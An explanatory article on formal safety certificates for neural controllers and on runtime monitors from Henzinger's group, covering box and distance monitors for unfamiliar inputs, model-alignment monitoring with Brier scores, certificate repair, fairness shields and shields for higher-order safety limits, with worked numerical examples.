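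Probabilities multiply along a route, so five controllers in a row with guarantees of 95% give only 77% overall, while five with 99% give 95%. The authors therefore also derived a tighter bound from the same V than the 2022 paper had. They showed that V falls on average by a fixed proportion at each step as well as by a fixed amount, and used this to reduce the bound on the failure probability by a further factor that shrinks exponentially. They tested the method in a simulated environment of nine rooms with random disturbances and report that breaking up the task was necessary for success.

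The earlier paper *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), by Lechner, Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Henzinger, concerns controllers whose weights are random. A separate network certifies that a set of weights is safe over unlimited time, and the controller rejects any weights outside that set.

### The model and the missing requirement

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the system. The user has to supply the equation for the next state, the probability distribution of the disturbance and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If that constant is too low, the verifier's margin is too small and the proof may be wrong. The theory also treats the controller as a function on real numbers, so rounding on a chip may make the real system differ from the model.

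A small omission can make a certificate worthless. Suppose that in the worked example a steady draught adds 0.3 to x at every step, and the engineer left it out of the model. Whenever x is above 0.4, the next value is at least 0.5x + 0.2, which is also above 0.4. A system that starts at 1 therefore never reaches the target, although its certificate gives a success probability of at least 95%. The certificate is mathematically correct, but for a system without the draught.

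Žikelić and colleagues recognize that models are usually imperfect approximations based on observed data, and they use random disturbances to represent this uncertainty. This is reasonable for errors that resemble the noise in the model, such as small gusts from varying directions. It doesn't help with the draught, which always pushes the same way, unless the engineer included it in the model. Detecting such a mismatch requires observing the real system, which is one reason Henzinger works on monitors.

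The specification can also be incomplete. A reach-avoid certificate does not cover what happens after the system arrives, so a drone could land in the target region and then roll into the unsafe one. The stability method rules this out only by assuming that the system stays in its region. Similarly, a certificate for avoiding two obstacles does not cover a third, and checking the certificate will not reveal that someone left the third out of the specification. The papers take the target and unsafe regions as given and offer no method for finding missing requirements.

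The problem is greater for proposals that extend certificates to AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues call for AI systems with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Barrett and Seshia are among the co-authors, but Henzinger is not. His controllers fit the same scheme on a small scale. The pendulum's equation is the world model, the target and unsafe regions are the specification, and V is the proof. That equation fits on two lines, but no one has a comparable model of a city or a definition of harm to the people in it.

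Supporters of such proposals reply that engineers can choose what they build. In a comment on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of them responds to the theorem that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The commenter argues that people only need to verify systems designed so that their safety can be verified, not arbitrary software. The learner-verifier loop supports this point because it trains controllers to suit the verifier. But designing a controller for verification makes the proof easier to find without making the model of the world more accurate.

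### Language models that propose certificates

The same commenter cites several experts who expected AI systems based on language models to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicts that this will make many safety applications possible. One use could be guessing certificates. Researchers already use language models to propose barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Existing methods depend on an expert's intuition about what form such a function should take, and a language model may be able to substitute for some of that intuition. As with V, a checker must confirm the proposed function before anyone can rely on it.

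This work, by other researchers, follows the division of labour in Henzinger's 2026 essay, in which a learned system produces evidence and separate software checks it.

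## Why did Henzinger turn to monitoring systems while they run?

A static proof covers every behaviour of a model, but as the unmodelled draught showed, it may not hold for the real system. Explaining his move to runtime verification in the March 2023 interview with Könighofer, Henzinger said that many people, himself included, had wrongly regarded it as a "poor man's version of verification". In his view it meets a practical need and raises interesting theoretical questions. Besides reporting success or failure, a monitor can measure how badly a system is failing, how well it performs and what resources it consumes. These measurements can be approximate. A third party can run the monitor, which Henzinger said increases trust in deployed systems.

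The European Research Council funds this work through an Advanced Grant called VAMOS. According to ISTA's *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software*, the project runs from January 2022 to December 2026 and has produced 96 publications. Some are about games and automata rather than monitoring. Henzinger's first monitor for neural networks is older than the grant.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

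An image classifier has to assign every image to one of the classes in its training data. If it has learned only cats and dogs, it will label a bicycle as one or the other, often with high confidence. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduces a monitor that can output "do not know" instead.

The monitor watches layers near the network's output, where images of the same class tend to produce similar values. To build it, an engineer runs the training images through the network and, for each class, records the lowest and highest value of each watched neuron. These ranges form the class's box. In the paper's two-neuron toy example, the box for one class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Suppose the network assigns a new input to that class, and the input produces the values 0.40 and 0.30. The second value is outside the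 box, so the monitor raises a warning. If a class's values form separate groups, it gets several smaller boxes.

The monitor is fast, processing 10,000 handwritten digits in about two seconds on a laptop. It never rejects an image that the engineer used to build it, but it may accept an unfamiliar image whose values happen to fall inside a box. Larger boxes cause fewer false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms.

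*Outside the Box* gives its detection and false-alarm rates only as bar charts. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) gives numbers for precision, the share of warnings that are correct. It compares the box monitor with a new distance-based monitor and with a simple rule that rejects any answer when the network's confidence is below 0.9.

| Data set | Box monitor | Confidence rule | Distance monitor |
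|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| German traffic signs | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The box monitor did worse than the confidence rule on three of the five data sets. On clothing, it was only slightly better than random warnings, which had a precision of 0.50 because about half of the images came from unknown classes at the start. Precision also doesn't count the unfamiliar images that a monitor misses.

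The distance monitor replaces the yes-or-no box with a number:

d = the largest value of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ over all watched neurons i

Here pᵢ is the neuron's value for the new input, cᵢ is the centre of the nearest group of training values, and rᵢ is half the width of the box around that group. The monitor initially warns when d exceeds 1. After a warning, a person supplies the correct label. If the network was right, the warning counts as a false alarm, and when the monitor's precision drops below 0.9, the system raises the threshold for that class. If the network was wrong, the system stores the image. Once it has enough examples of a new class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognize that class.

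This worked well on digits, where the retrained network reached 97% accuracy. On colour photographs it reached only 54%, compared with 79% for a network trained on all the classes from the start. The method also needs a lot of labelling, with up to 3,000 requests on the digits alone. It assumes that someone who always gives the correct label is available in real time, which the paper acknowledges may not be true in medical imaging, for example.

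Boxes can also support a static proof. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how an engineer can verify a network by assuming that the values in a watched layer stay inside a box, then use a monitor to check that assumption while the network runs. This avoids the need for a mathematical definition of a road image. The proof no longer applies when the monitor raises an alarm, so frequent false alarms would make it much less useful.

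### Does the model still match the system?

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean how well a mathematical model fits the real system, not whether an AI shares human values. The monitor is meant for probabilistic models, such as those behind the supermartingale certificates, and tests whether a model predicts the system's next state well.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes the actual next state and scores the prediction. One option is the Brier score:

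score = the sum, over all possible states, of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for every other state, so lower scores are better. The monitor averages the scores and puts an interval around the average. The interval estimates the average *expected* score, which the monitor cannot observe because it depends on the system's true probabilities.

An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one moment chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every step has many chances to get a misleading result. The monitor uses a wider interval from the statistics of forecasting, which has a stronger guarantee:

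P(at every step t, the interval contains the true average expected score) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses δ, the permitted probability of error. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the interval is never wrong, however long the monitor runs. This holds even if the system changes over time.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, but the model predicts 0.5. The model then scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 on every toss. A perfect model, which predicts 0.8, scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for heads and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 for tails. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32.

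The score is hard to interpret on its own because even a perfect model can't predict individual tosses. A perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.50, the same as the bad model of the biased coin. The paper therefore adds a second monitor that compares two models on the same observations. It tracks the difference between their scores, which for the two models of the biased coin is expected to be 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. When the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the monitor reports which model has predicted better. With δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires about 550 tosses to separate the two models.

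Henzinger and colleagues tested the comparison on eight systems from PRISM, a standard collection of probabilistic models. They damaged each model in two ways and compared each damaged version with four reference models, including the true one and one that treats all states as equally likely. They first inverted the probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely. The monitor needed an average of 29 to 78 observations to establish that these models were worse than every reference model. For the second kind of damage, they added small random errors. Most of these comparisons took between 63 and 562 observations, but 4 of the 32 were still undecided after 1,000. Three of those four were comparisons with the true model, which suggests the errors did little harm in those systems.

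In a separate speed test on artificial data, the basic monitor took about 260 microseconds per step with a million possible states. The time and memory it needs per step do not grow with the length of the run.

A good average score can hide a dangerous mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, and it puts the probability of staying safe at 90%. The real system can leave the group through a rare transition, so it will eventually become unsafe. A weighted monitor, which gives such transitions more importance, detected the mismatch earlier than the basic monitor. But the user has to choose the weights, and the paper has no systematic method for deriving them from a specification.

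The monitor also has to observe the system's full state. A drone's monitor would need the drone's actual position and speed, not just a blurred camera image. The result covers only the observations so far. If someone swaps the coin tomorrow, today's good score is no evidence about the new coin, and after a long run of good predictions the average will be slow to reflect the change.

### Repairing a controller and its certificate

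Monitoring can also produce training data. The learner-verifier loop needs equations for the system, but engineers sometimes have only a simulator or a machine they can run. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) replaces the verifier in the loop with a monitor.

Their certificate for safety is a barrier function B, which has to meet three conditions:

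- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change is at least −B.

The third condition limits how fast B can fall. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as B does, so B never becomes negative and the system never becomes unsafe. The monitor checks these conditions at each observed state and estimates the rate of change from two successive observations. States that break a condition become new training data for the controller and the certificate.

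Henzinger and his colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of the unsafe region 93.99% of the time. Retraining on states that were already unsafe raised this to 96.61%, and adding violations of the certificate's conditions to the retraining raised it to 99.13%. The second method also needed fewer new examples, 548 compared with 878. This is good evidence that a certificate is useful for training even when no one can prove it correct.

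The repaired certificate is still not a proof, because its third condition held about 91% of the time, up from 45%, and a valid certificate has to meet it everywhere. Yu and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that a repaired controller is correct, or even better than the original, although they never saw one get worse. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

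### Fairness over a sequence of decisions

A lending program can be fair on average and still favour one group during its first few hundred decisions. Fairness monitors, which Henzinger's group has developed since 2023, estimate this kind of bias while the program is in use. A common measure is the acceptance rate of group A minus that of group B. An outside auditor could calculate it, because it requires only the decisions and each person's group. Fairness monitors therefore fit Henzinger's idea of third-party monitoring better than the box monitor, which needs access to the inside of the network.

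A shield can also change the decisions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, use the example of two companies that pay equally for advertising, so each should receive between 40% and 60% of the slots. A simple shield steps in only when a decision would push a company's share outside that range. If company A has had 40 of the first 100 slots and the program tries to give the next one to B, A's share would fall to 40/101, just under 40%, so the shield gives the slot to A instead.

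An energy shield intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the sequence becomes less fair. In one version, the probability is 4(μ − 0.5)², where μ is A's share so far. If A has 60% of the slots, the shield overrules 4% of further decisions in A's favour, and at 80% it overrules 36%. If the program favours A 65% of the time, any such shield that brings the long-run share to 50% has to change 15% of all decisions.

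The share provably converges to a chosen value if the program's own tendency stays constant. The short-term guarantee is weaker. For a fair program and a permitted range of 40% to 60%, the proved upper limit on the probability of being outside the range after t decisions is 2·exp(−t/3,200). This limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until about 2,200 decisions. When a shield is designed, the risk is calculated exactly for the early decisions, and the formula is used only for later ones.

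They also compared energy shields with two of the group's 2025 fairness shields on data about income, credit and criminal justice. After 500 people, the average difference in acceptance rates was 0.026 with the energy shield, and 0.036 and 0.072 with the older ones. The energy shield changed about 25 decisions on average, while the older shield with the 0.072 difference changed only 6. All three averages were well within the permitted difference of 0.15, so an operator who only needs to meet that limit might prefer that older shield. Any of these shields may treat two identical applicants differently because of earlier decisions.

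### Can a monitor act in time?

Like the thermostat alarm at 18 degrees, a monitor may detect a failure only after it has happened. A later correction can fix an unfair sequence of decisions but not a collision. Statistical monitors are particularly slow because they have to collect evidence. In the draught example, the model rules out every new value, so a simple check would detect the error at the first step, but with δ = 0.05 the average Brier score would need between 20 and 30 steps to show that the model was wrong.

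Prediction can give earlier warnings. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger built a second monitor that estimates the shortest time in which the system could reach an unsafe state or break a certificate condition, given a limit on its acceleration. In the two runs they plot, one with a drone and one with a ship, the certificate gave a warning before the system was due to reach the unsafe region. Two runs are little evidence, and the researchers used the warnings for retraining, not to stop a vehicle. An early warning helps only if a safe action is still available and something is ready to take it.

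A shield can block dangerous actions before harm becomes unavoidable. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends this idea to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For example, suppose a car moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most 1 in each step. At a speed of 4 cells per step, it needs at least another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. With only five free cells ahead, it cannot avoid a crash, even though it has not yet broken any rule.

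To find such situations in advance, the method treats driving as a game between the controller and unpredictable disturbances. It first marks every situation in which every available action could break a limit immediately. It then marks every situation in which every action could lead to one already marked, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. During driving, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation. The car never breaks a limit as long as the model is accurate and the car starts in an unmarked situation. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

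A situation has to include some of the car's past, since the car's speed can't be worked out from its current position alone. The authors prove that remembering the last k positions is enough for a limit of order k, where speed has order 1, acceleration 2 and jerk 3. They also prove that fewer are not always enough for order 2 and above.

The number of situations grows quickly with k, so the method processes the limits in order. It starts with position and speed and discards every situation that is already unsafe before it adds acceleration. On a grid of about 540 by 120 cells, this produced a shield in 24 seconds, while two methods that handle all the limits at once exceeded the one-minute timeout. With a faster car and looser limits, the early stages ruled out almost nothing and all three methods timed out.

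The guarantee depends on a finite model with a known limit on disturbances, which was one or two cells per step in most of the tests. A stronger gust, or ice that makes braking less effective, could leave the car with no safe action. An alignment monitor might detect that the model no longer fits, but only after observing the car's behaviour on the ice. The shield also needs accurate positions for the car and the obstacles, so if a camera system fails to detect a wall, the shield will allow the car to drive into it.
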